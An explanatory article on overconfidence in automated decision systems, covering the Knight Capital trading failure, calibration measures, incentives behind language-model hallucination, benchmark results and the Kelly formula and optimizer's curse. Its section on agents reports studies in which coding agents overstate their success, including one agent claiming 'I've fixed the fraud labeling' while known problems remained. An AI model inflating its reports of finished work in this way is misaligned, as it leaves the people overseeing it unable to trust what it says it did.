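# Overconfidence in automated decision systems as a cause of systemic failure

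## Basic terms and a first case: Knight Capital in 2012

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make choices people once made one at a time, such as which shares to buy, which e-mails to block, how far to move an aircraft's control surfaces, or which command to run next on a server. Most of them work without anyone approving each choice. This makes them fast and cheap, but it also means a program can act on a wrong conclusion many times before a person notices. An overconfident system acts, or reports, as though it were more likely to be right than it is. In a large automated failure, it is often hard to tell how much of the damage came from overconfidence and how much from an ordinary software fault, partly because people use "overconfidence" to mean several different things.

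### Terms

A decision system is software that uses data to make a choice, then carries it out or passes it on. It may follow fixed rules, as does a digital thermostat that starts the boiler below 18 degrees, or use a model learned from data, as a bank's fraud detector may.

Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a system reports, like the 80% next to the rain cloud in a weather app. Many systems report no such probability. Implied confidence is the probability of being right needed to justify what a system does, and an observer can work it out from the stakes whether or not the system reports one. A mail filter that permanently deletes suspected spam has a higher implied confidence than one that moves it to a junk folder, because wrongly deleting a message does more harm than misfiling it.

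Suppose acting brings a gain *G* if the system is right and a loss *L* if it is wrong, while doing nothing brings zero. If the system is right with probability *p*, acting is better on average than doing nothing only when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is ten times the gain, this threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If the loss is a hundred times the gain, the threshold is about 99%.

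Overconfidence is stated or implied confidence that is higher than the true chance of being right. A weather app's forecasts are overconfident if it rains on only 60% of the days when the app shows a 90% chance of rain. Overtaking on a blind bend implies too much confidence that the road ahead is clear, whatever the driver would say if asked.

A systemic failure spreads beyond the component where it began and impairs the whole system, as when one broken-down train at a junction stops services across a region. Tight coupling is a connection between parts so direct or fast that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Cars travelling a few metres apart on a motorway are tightly coupled.

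The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of tight coupling by studying the near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought large accidents were close to inevitable in systems that combine tight coupling with "complex interactions", meaning sequences of events that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) draw on 189 interviews with market participants to argue that automated share trading has both properties. Trading programs monitor the same electronic list of buy and sell orders, and the fastest respond to changes within millionths or even billionths of a second.

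### What happened at Knight

Knight Capital was a broker in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of August 1, 2012, one of its programs lost it more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings. The firm's own quarterly filing, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), also traces the loss to newly installed trading software but gives an earlier figure of $440 million.

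The program was SMARS, a high-speed order router. It received customers' orders ("parent" orders) from other parts of Knight's platform and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent.

The fault lay in Power Peg, an old SMARS function. It had a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still call it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS sequence and did not retest Power Peg. After that, any order that called Power Peg would make it keep sending child orders even once the parent was filled.

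In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could use the Retail Liquidity Program, which the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was to launch on August 1. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had switched Power Peg on. From July 27 staff installed the code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did. As a result, the same flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

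The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when some orders for pre-market trading set off automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of these to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, staff did not generally read them on arrival, and nobody acted on them.

In the first 45 minutes or so after trading opened, 212 small customer orders went through Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for each of them regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's order system registered that the parent orders were full, but that information never reached SMARS. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. It averaged roughly 1,500 trades a second and nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight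 ended up owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it had not meant to buy, and it was short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares that it did not own.

Senior staff could see that something was wrong. The unwanted trades were accumulating in the "33 Account", which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, and Knight's positions that morning were more than three thousand times that amount. But no automated control connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when volume was high. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

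The technology team searched for the fault in the live system while the orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse because Power Peg was still on those servers, and flagged orders now triggered it there as they had on the eighth.

### Five stages of an error

The Knight failure divides into stages that are useful for analyzing other automated failures. The SEC found that a safeguard was missing at nearly every stage.

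1. A wrong internal state. Inside Power Peg a full order was indistinguishable from an empty one. The SEC thought a retest in 2005 could have exposed the disabled counter, and that a simple double-check of the 2012 installation could have averted the whole event.
2. Action without a check. Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Knight did cap how far an order's price could stray from the best market quote, at 9.5%, but the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. It was also a check on price, and the trouble with these orders was that no customer wanted them.
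3. Repetition at speed. Dividing the loss by the number of executions gives about $115 each, an amount Knight could have absorbed without noticing. No firm-wide capital limit cut off the flow once the total became dangerous.
4. Spread to others. The orders moved share prices, and everybody else who traded those shares that morning dealt at the altered prices.
5. Late stopping. Knight had no procedure telling its technology staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so they tried to diagnose it while it ran.

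The stages can be years apart. The wrong state at Knight lay dormant for seven years, and the failed repair then started the sequence again on seven more servers. Knight had already had a similar fault in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend disaster drill to produce live price quotes on the Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but, according to the SEC, did not check more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

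### How far the harm went

Knight's trades immediately affected other traders, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some better. The SEC found that in 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of these, they made up more than half the volume, and the price moved by over 10%. Most of the distorted trades stood. The Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012) reported that the exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, and only those made at prices 30% or more away from the opening price.

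The market as a whole barely moved. The S&P 500 lost a little over 4 points and quickly regained them. By 12:45 p.m., the Dow Jones average was up a quarter of a percent (WGBH, 2012).

Some of the damage was slower and harder to see. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2020), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, found that the stocks in which the firm had built up large positions moved by about 4% during the glitch, up where it was buying and down where it was selling. Prices and the gap between buying and selling quotes returned to normal within a day, but large institutions' trading costs stayed higher for more than a week. In their 2018 draft, Bogousslavsky and colleagues also looked at the stocks for which the firm was the designated market maker, the dealer assigned to keep trade in a stock going. All of these became harder to trade in the two days before another firm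 took over, even those the runaway orders had hardly touched. The firm's weakened state was probably the cause, since the runaway orders had mostly been in other stocks. The damage also spread to options on the affected stocks. Linn and Kapadia (2019), in *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices for these options widened by as much as a third.

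Knight was by far the hardest hit. Its shares fell 32% on the Wednesday and 63% on the Thursday, and the loss was larger than its revenue for the previous quarter, as Popper (2012) reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*. The firm admitted in a filing that there was "substantial doubt" that it could carry on. It survived by selling investors $400 million of preferred stock, convertible into about 73% of its common shares, and merged with a competitor, GETCO, the following year. Knight maintained that the erroneous orders had not hurt its clients.

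Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, credited measures the agency had adopted after the market-wide "Flash Crash" of May 2010 with keeping the failure from spreading further, in a statement that the law firm CMS (2012) excerpted in *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue*. Circuit breakers paused trading in individual stocks whose prices swung sharply, and clear rules determined which trades the exchanges could cancel. Schapiro was judging her own agency's work, though the NYSE also believed its circuit breakers had operated normally. The rescue must have mattered as well, since a firm of this size received new capital in only five days.

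This was clearly a systemic failure for Knight, because a missed installation on a single server put the whole company's survival in doubt, but the term is too strong for what happened to the US stock market. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* argues similarly that no flash crash had come close to breaking the financial system, because prices rebound once people recognise a malfunction and see no bad economic news behind it. Min and Borch treat Knight as a firm-level collapse with ripple effects on markets, which seems about right.

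### Is this overconfidence at all?

Knight is not an example of overconfidence if the term means stated confidence that is too high. Its router had a counter in the wrong place, and it never estimated the probability that an order was unfilled. The SEC blamed the deployment, the controls and the supervision, and its findings do not depend on the idea of overconfidence.

The answer is different if we measure implied confidence. Each child order made sense only if the customer still needed shares. A mistaken one cost Knight about $115 on average (less for the first few, since the loss grew with the size of the position). Suppose a correct one earned Knight a dollar, an invented figure, though the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The threshold is then 115/116, so sending the order would have been reasonable only with about 99% certainty that the customer's order was still open. The true chance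 was tiny. Even if each of the 212 customer orders had needed a hundred executions, only about half a percent of the 4 million would have been right. By this measure, SMARS was overconfident by nearly 100 percentage points.

Philosophers have long inferred people's confidence from their actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces this method to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who measured a person's degree of belief by the bets the person would accept. Ramsey observed that every decision is in a sense a bet. The standard problem with the method is that actions depend on desires as well as beliefs, and an action alone does not show how much each contributed. A person who turns down a good bet may doubt the odds or may just dislike gambling.

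Experiments on large language models (LLMs) show the same difficulty in machines. LLMs produce text and can direct other software. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exam questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost up to 100, and declining to answer scored zero. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never declined, and their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of about 51% on a very hard exam and still kept answering. Its score under the high penalties, scaled for their size, was −0.69. When the researchers used the model's own stated confidence to decide which questions it should skip, the score rose to almost exactly zero. "Overconfident" describes this behavior poorly, since the models seem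 to have ignored the penalty for an error rather than misjudged its likelihood.

This gap is narrower in stronger models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of LLMs about 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They framed the question about each case in 16 ways, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single number per case was enough to predict the answers well across all the framings. Smolin and Wilder interpret this number as the model's degree of belief. It predicted much less for weaker models. A strong LLM's implied confidence may therefore track something in the system that is also reflected in its reports. SMARS had nothing of this kind, and the 99% is entirely an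 observer's calculation.

Defining overconfidence this broadly also makes the term explain little. Almost any automated action that turns out wrong and expensive will count as overconfident, so calling it that adds nothing about the cause. The term is more useful before the event, as a design question. Anyone who had asked in 2005 what level of confidence should be required before a router commits the firm's capital 1,500 times a second would have had a good reason to pay for a check on its output.

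The label "overconfidence" can also point to the wrong repair. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a language model that played a game with hidden information and reported its belief separately from its move. Of the 62 captures it made at high stated confidence, one was correct. A developer can compare that stated confidence with the results and correct it. Knight's system had no probabilities to correct, so the same repair would not have reduced the firm's losses.

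If anyone at Knight was overconfident in the everyday sense, it was more likely the people than the software, though the SEC's order does not record how sure they were. In 2011 staff checked whether the firm's safeguards met the SEC's market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their automated trading. They concluded that the safeguards did, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. On the morning of the failure, somebody decided that the new code was to blame and removed it from seven working servers while the market was open.

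## How a system comes to be confident and wrong

Knight's router produced no confidence score, so nobody could have compared its confidence with its results. Many learned systems do produce one. A spam filter may score each message between 0 and 1. An AI agent, a program (usually built on an LLM) that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks on its own, will give a percentage if asked whether its work is correct. Anyone who records the results can check how good these numbers are, though "good" can mean two different things.

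### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) recounts a strict version of this idea that the statistician Philip Dawid described in 1982 using weather forecasts. It should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other percentage the forecaster uses.

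Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the mismatch to one number. An evaluator sorts the decisions into groups by stated confidence, measures the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right decisions, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |share right − average stated confidence|

Here *n* is the number of decisions in a group, *N* is the total, and the sum runs over the groups. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions at 95% confidence and gets 80 right, then makes 100 at 60% and gets 60 right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 7.5 points.

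The formula does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If the system had got 75 of the second hundred right, it would have been 15 points overconfident in one group and 15 points underconfident in the other. Its ECE would be 15 points, yet its average confidence (77.5%) would equal its overall success rate. Studies of overconfidence therefore often also report the signed difference between these two figures.

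Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is well calibrated on average but has no discrimination, so the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

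The 200 decisions in the first example have an AUROC of about 0.62. Relabeling every "95%" as "80%", which is roughly what recalibration methods do, would cut the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.62, because the order of the decisions would stay the same.

Both properties matter once a system acts on its own confidence scores. If a wrong action loses ten times what a right one gains, acting makes sense only above 91% confidence. The system in the example would act on its first hundred decisions, gaining 80 units and losing 200. After the relabeling it would never act, which avoids the net loss of 120 units, but only better discrimination would let it pick out the decisions worth acting on.

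### Scores far from the training data

Many classifiers compute a raw score for each possible answer and convert the scores into percentages with a function called softmax. With two possible answers, the confidence in the higher-scoring one depends only on the difference *d* between the scores and equals 1/(1 + e^−*d*).

Suppose a fraud detector trained on payments of up to $1,000 has learned that larger payments are more suspicious. Its score, *d*, is the amount divided by 500, which the logistic function converts into a confidence that the payment is fraudulent. A $1,000 payment gets a confidence of 88%, and a $5,000 payment gets 99.995%, although the training data included no payments of that size. The percentage depends on how far the payment lies from the boundary between "fraud" and "honest", not on how many similar payments were in the training data.

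Neural networks can fail in the same way. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give high-confidence answers on inputs far enough from their training data. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated even on ordinary test data, unlike those of a decade earlier.

A system that is well calibrated in testing can also lose that calibration in use because of distribution shift, which occurs when the data it meets differ from the data its developers built or tested it on. Suppose a company tests a mail filter on a mailbox where half the messages are spam, and nine in ten of the messages that score 90% really are spam. The company then uses the filter on a mailbox where only one message in ten is spam. If spam and ordinary mail each look the same as before, only half of the messages scoring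 90% will now be spam, because ordinary mail outnumbers spam nine to one, which cancels the nine-to-one odds behind the score. The filter still gives these messages a score of 90%, so the score doesn't show that the filter has become overconfident.

Language models also receive unfamiliar inputs. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training text and that some models may get wrong. When DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, they think the main problem was probably a weak model rather than distribution shift, since DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

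### Training that rewards guessing

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace this to both pretraining and post-training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in the text follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. To show why this causes errors, Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They use the model's own probabilities to do the sorting, on an even mix of the two kinds, and prove that roughly

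share of generated statements that are wrong ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

with some correction terms that are small in cases like birthdays. A model can only sort dates it has never seen by chance, so it gets about half of them wrong, and nearly every such date it generates will be wrong too. A related result covers facts that the model saw just once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

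Such a model can still be well calibrated. It may correctly spread its probability over all 365 dates and then state one of them as fact, in which case only the implied confidence is too high. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could improve its training score by rescaling them. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well.

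That second stage, post-training, could teach models to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never scores worse on average than declining to answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but under its grading guide "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer that looked fair but contained a hallucination.

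Human judgment can add to the problem. Many developers train a "reward model" to predict which answers people will prefer and then use it to train the language model. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns to score such answers higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering improves the expected score only above 90% confidence. This is the threshold *L*/(*G* + *L*) again, with a gain *G* of one point and a loss *L* of nine. A penalty may not be enough to change behavior, however. The models in the exam experiment by Wang and colleagues kept answering even when an error lost them a hundred points.

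Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is avoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can give the true answer to every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid hallucinating by looking up answers in a fixed list, doing arithmetic with a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. These claims are compatible if saying "I don't know" doesn't count as a hallucination. A useful model would also have some calibration to build on, since the *SHS* paper reports that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

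### How often current models decline to answer

AA-Omniscience is a test that penalizes wrong guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The questions come from law, health, software engineering and three other broad fields, and each has a short, exact answer. Models get no web access or other tools and are told to answer only if confident. The original test had 6,000 questions. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

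A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis then reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It runs from −100 to 100.

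Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, leads the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between these figures is the share of incorrect answers, about 12%. Fable 5.2 failed to give a fully correct answer 21% of the time, and in about 57% of those cases it gave an incorrect one, despite the instruction to answer only if confident.

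A model can have a low hallucination rate because it often declines to answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest rate, 4%, so at most about 4% of its responses to the whole test were incorrect. Its caution came with fewer correct answers. No model other than Fable 5.2 has a net score above 64, so Carbon at this setting can't have got more than about two-thirds of the questions right. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably knows far less than Carbon or Fable 5.2, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

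Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Suppose Carbon got 60% right, and so about 1.6% wrong. If an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains, Fable 5.2 leads by 67 points to 58. If an error loses twice as many, Carbon leads by 57 to 55.

Scores have risen a lot in a year. When the test launched in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. Most of the rise seems to come from greater knowledge. Claude 4.1 Opus's net score and its accuracy of 36% imply a hallucination rate of about 49%, slightly lower than Fable 5.2's. The comparison is loose because v1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and the remaining ones may lead to more errors.

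The 57% and the 4% are not calibration errors, because AA-Omniscience does not collect stated probabilities that could be compared with the results. The hallucination rate also excludes correct answers. A model that answered every question with 99% stated confidence and was right 99% of the time would have a calibration error of zero and a hallucination rate of 100%.

Fable 5.2 looks different when judged by implied confidence. Excluding partial answers, about 87% of the answers it gave were correct. The net score subtracts one point for an error, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Answering was therefore justified on average, though some individual answers may have had a lower chance than that. It would not have been justified on average if the penalty for errors were ten times as large.

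### Agents that predict their own success

An agent takes many steps to complete a task, so its confidence has to account for all of them. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate their chances of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real software projects. The average task required changing 107 lines across about four files.

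One copy of each model did the work while another estimated the probability of success. The estimator could read the project's files but could not run tests. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the first copy had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and afterwards it saw the finished change. In a final variant, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

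| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate for finished work when the true rate was 35%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the success estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

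The confidence estimates generally fell as the work went on, and Claude Opus 4.5 even became too pessimistic. Confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so the decline was little sign of growing awareness of trouble. A developer who stopped every run with falling confidence would also have stopped runs that were going to succeed.

Seeing the finished change did not clearly help either. The AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after it for all three models: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change makes the estimator more confident. In one case, the estimate was 45% before the work, with a note that the model might not know the exact setting the task required. The estimate rose to 82% after the change was made,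 but the change failed.

The differences in AUROC may be due to chance, because with only 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the 95% intervals are wide. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they run from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The overconfidence is much too large to be due to chance.

Asking the models to find bugs lowered the calibration error of all three, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. It also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT-5.2-Codex improved only because it lowered its estimates almost equally across the board, by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. A standard statistical correction applied to the ordinary estimates did far better, with an error of 0.01. The other two models lowered their estimates more on failures than on successes, which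 would make the estimates better at distinguishing the two, but these differences were not statistically significant.

The estimates held little information, as a comparison with a very simple rule shows. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Someone who knew only that GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, and answered "35%" every time, would have scored 0.23. The model's best score, with the bug-finding prompt, was 0.31. Always answering with the overall success rate also beats every estimate the other two models made before or after the work.

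Agreement between the models was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Before the work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt after the work, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct. Unanimous mistakes fell from about 76 tasks to 27, but the timing changed as well as the prompt, so the whole drop can't be attributed to looking for bugs. Correlated errors, which several systems tend to share, weaken any safeguard that relies on a vote.

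### Newer agents

Developers have since replaced all three of these models, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on computer tasks from the task description alone. GLM-5.2, a strong model whose weights anyone can download, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. All three lowered their predictions on the harder set, but their success rates fell further. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

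Overconfidence doesn't appear in every new model. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild programs from scratch and then estimate their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to overestimate, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for work that earned less than 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than ten points. On one especially hard program, though, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both predicted about 70 but scored 7 and 14.5. These studies were small and preliminary. The gaps are also not directly comparable with those in Kaddour and colleagues' table, because a predicted test score is not a probability of success.

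Agents also convey confidence in ordinary words. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can do the work of senior engineers, Claude Opus 5.5 opened a report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although known labeling problems remained. The graders failed it on the task. Sonnet 5.5 repaired less but said exactly what it had fixed, what remained and what it couldn't fix without the real data.

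*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how well models discriminate between correct and incorrect work. Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each reviewed 2,180 pieces of finished code and accepted or rejected each one without knowing who had written it. The pieces came in pairs, one correct and one wrong, written by the same agent for the same request. On average, the models' verdicts were right 53% of the time.

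The reviewers differed mainly in strictness. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models caught more of it, but they also rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. Every reviewer accepted correct code at a rate at most 15 percentage points higher than wrong code. A team that switched from a lenient reviewer to a strict one would let fewer errors through but also send back about half of the correct code.

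## How confidence turns into action and stakes

How confident a system needs to be depends on how much harm an error would do. A code reviewer that is right 53% of the time may be good enough for a script that someone will run once and delete, but not for software that moves money. Errors also do more harm if the system puts more at stake when its confidence is higher.

### The break-even threshold

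The threshold *L*/(*G* + *L*), which Knight's router fell so far short of, comes from the average result of a decision that gains *G* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *L*:

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only when *p*(*G* + *L*) is greater than *L*, and dividing by *G* + *L* gives the threshold.

For example, a program might delete files it judges to be unused. If a correct deletion saves $1 of storage and a wrong one costs $20 of recovery work, deleting saves money on average only when the program is right more than 20/21, or 95.2%, of the time. The program reports 97% confidence, so its owner expects to gain 0.97 × $1 − 0.03 × $20 = $0.37 per deletion and lets it run. If the program is right only 85% of the time, the average result is 0.85 × $1 − 0.15 × $20 = −$2.15 per deletion. Over 10,000 deletions, the owner would lose about $21,500 instead of gaining the expected $3,700.

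Each percentage point of overconfidence costs (*G* + *L*)/100, which here is 21 cents per deletion, so the same miscalibration costs more as the stakes rise. Whether the program is still worth using depends on whether its true accuracy is above the threshold. If a wrong deletion cost only $2, the threshold would be 67%. The program would earn $0.55 per deletion rather than the expected $0.91, and its owner would still be right to use it.

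The rule uses only averages, so it doesn't account for whether the owner can afford a run of losses. That depends on how much of the owner's money is at risk in each decision.

### How much to stake

Many systems choose an amount as well as an action. A trading program decides how many shares to buy, and a lender's software sets a credit limit. The standard formula for such choices comes from John Kelly, a Bell Labs researcher who published it in 1956. For a repeated bet that either doubles the stake or loses it, capital grows fastest in the long run if the bettor stakes a fraction 2*p* − 1 of their capital each time, where *p* is the probability of winning. With a 60% chance of winning, that fraction is 20%.

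If the bettor stakes a fraction *f*, capital typically grows each round by a factor of

(1 + *f*)^*p* × (1 − *f*)^(1 − *p*)

The true chance of winning determines *p* in this formula, but the bettor's belief determines *f*. In the table, the true chance is always 60% and only the belief varies. The last column assumes 30 wins in 50 rounds, the expected number.

| Believed chance of winning | Stake | Growth per round | $1,000 after 50 rounds |
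|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | $1,000 |
| 55% | 10% | +1.5% | $2,120 |
| 60% | 20% | +2.0% | $2,740 |
| 65% | 30% | +1.5% | $2,090 |
| 70% | 40% | −0.2% | $885 |
| 80% | 60% | −8.1% | $15 |
| 90% | 80% | −25% | less than a cent |

The bet is favorable in every row. Even at a 60% stake, the average gain is 12% a round. But that average depends on rare winning streaks that produce enormous fortunes, while the typical bettor loses nearly everything. *Size Matters*, an illustrated explanation of the formula, uses the same 60% bet and shows growth turning into decline at a stake of about 40%. Overestimating the chance of winning by ten percentage points is therefore enough to eliminate growth. Underestimating it by ten points also leaves the bettor with no growth, but underestimating it further does no more harm because the bettor is already not betting.

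Ziemba, a finance scholar, warns that errors in the estimates used for Kelly betting, especially estimates of average returns, can bankrupt the bettor. A common precaution is to stake only part of what the formula recommends. If someone who puts the chance of winning at 80% stakes half the recommended amount, or 30% of their capital, that capital grows by 1.5% a round instead of shrinking by 8%. Morse shows that this is equivalent to averaging one's own probability with the one implied by the odds, so halving the stake amounts to treating the 80% as 65%. A cap on exposure also limits the damage, and it can be set without estimating how overconfident the system is.

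The simple formula assumes that a losing bet loses the whole stake. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, criticizes people who apply it to ordinary investments. In its example, an investment has a 60% chance of gaining 20% and a 40% chance of losing 20%. The simple formula recommends investing 20% of a portfolio, but because only a fifth of that money is at risk, the stake that maximizes growth is the entire portfolio. An overpriced house also usually loses only a small part of its value. But a buyer who borrows 90% of the price can still lose most of their own money, since a 7% fall in the price wipes out 70% of it.

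### Choosing the option that looks best

When a system compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick one that it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are right on average.

Suppose ten houses are each worth $400,000, and a valuation program estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5%. The highest of the ten estimates is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average, or about 7.7%, so a buyer who chooses the house with the highest estimate and pays that price overpays by about $31,000 on average. The average overestimate grows with the number of houses compared, from 4.2% with three houses to 12.5% with a hundred.

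The program's bias appears only among the houses the buyer chooses, not across all ten, so a test on a random sample of cases can miss it.

Real houses differ in value, which helps, because a high estimate is then partly a sign of a better house. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler replaced some faulty simulation results but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. Their remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to pull each estimate towards the average for similar options. In the simplest case, the fraction of an apparent advantage to believe is

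(spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (size of errors)²]

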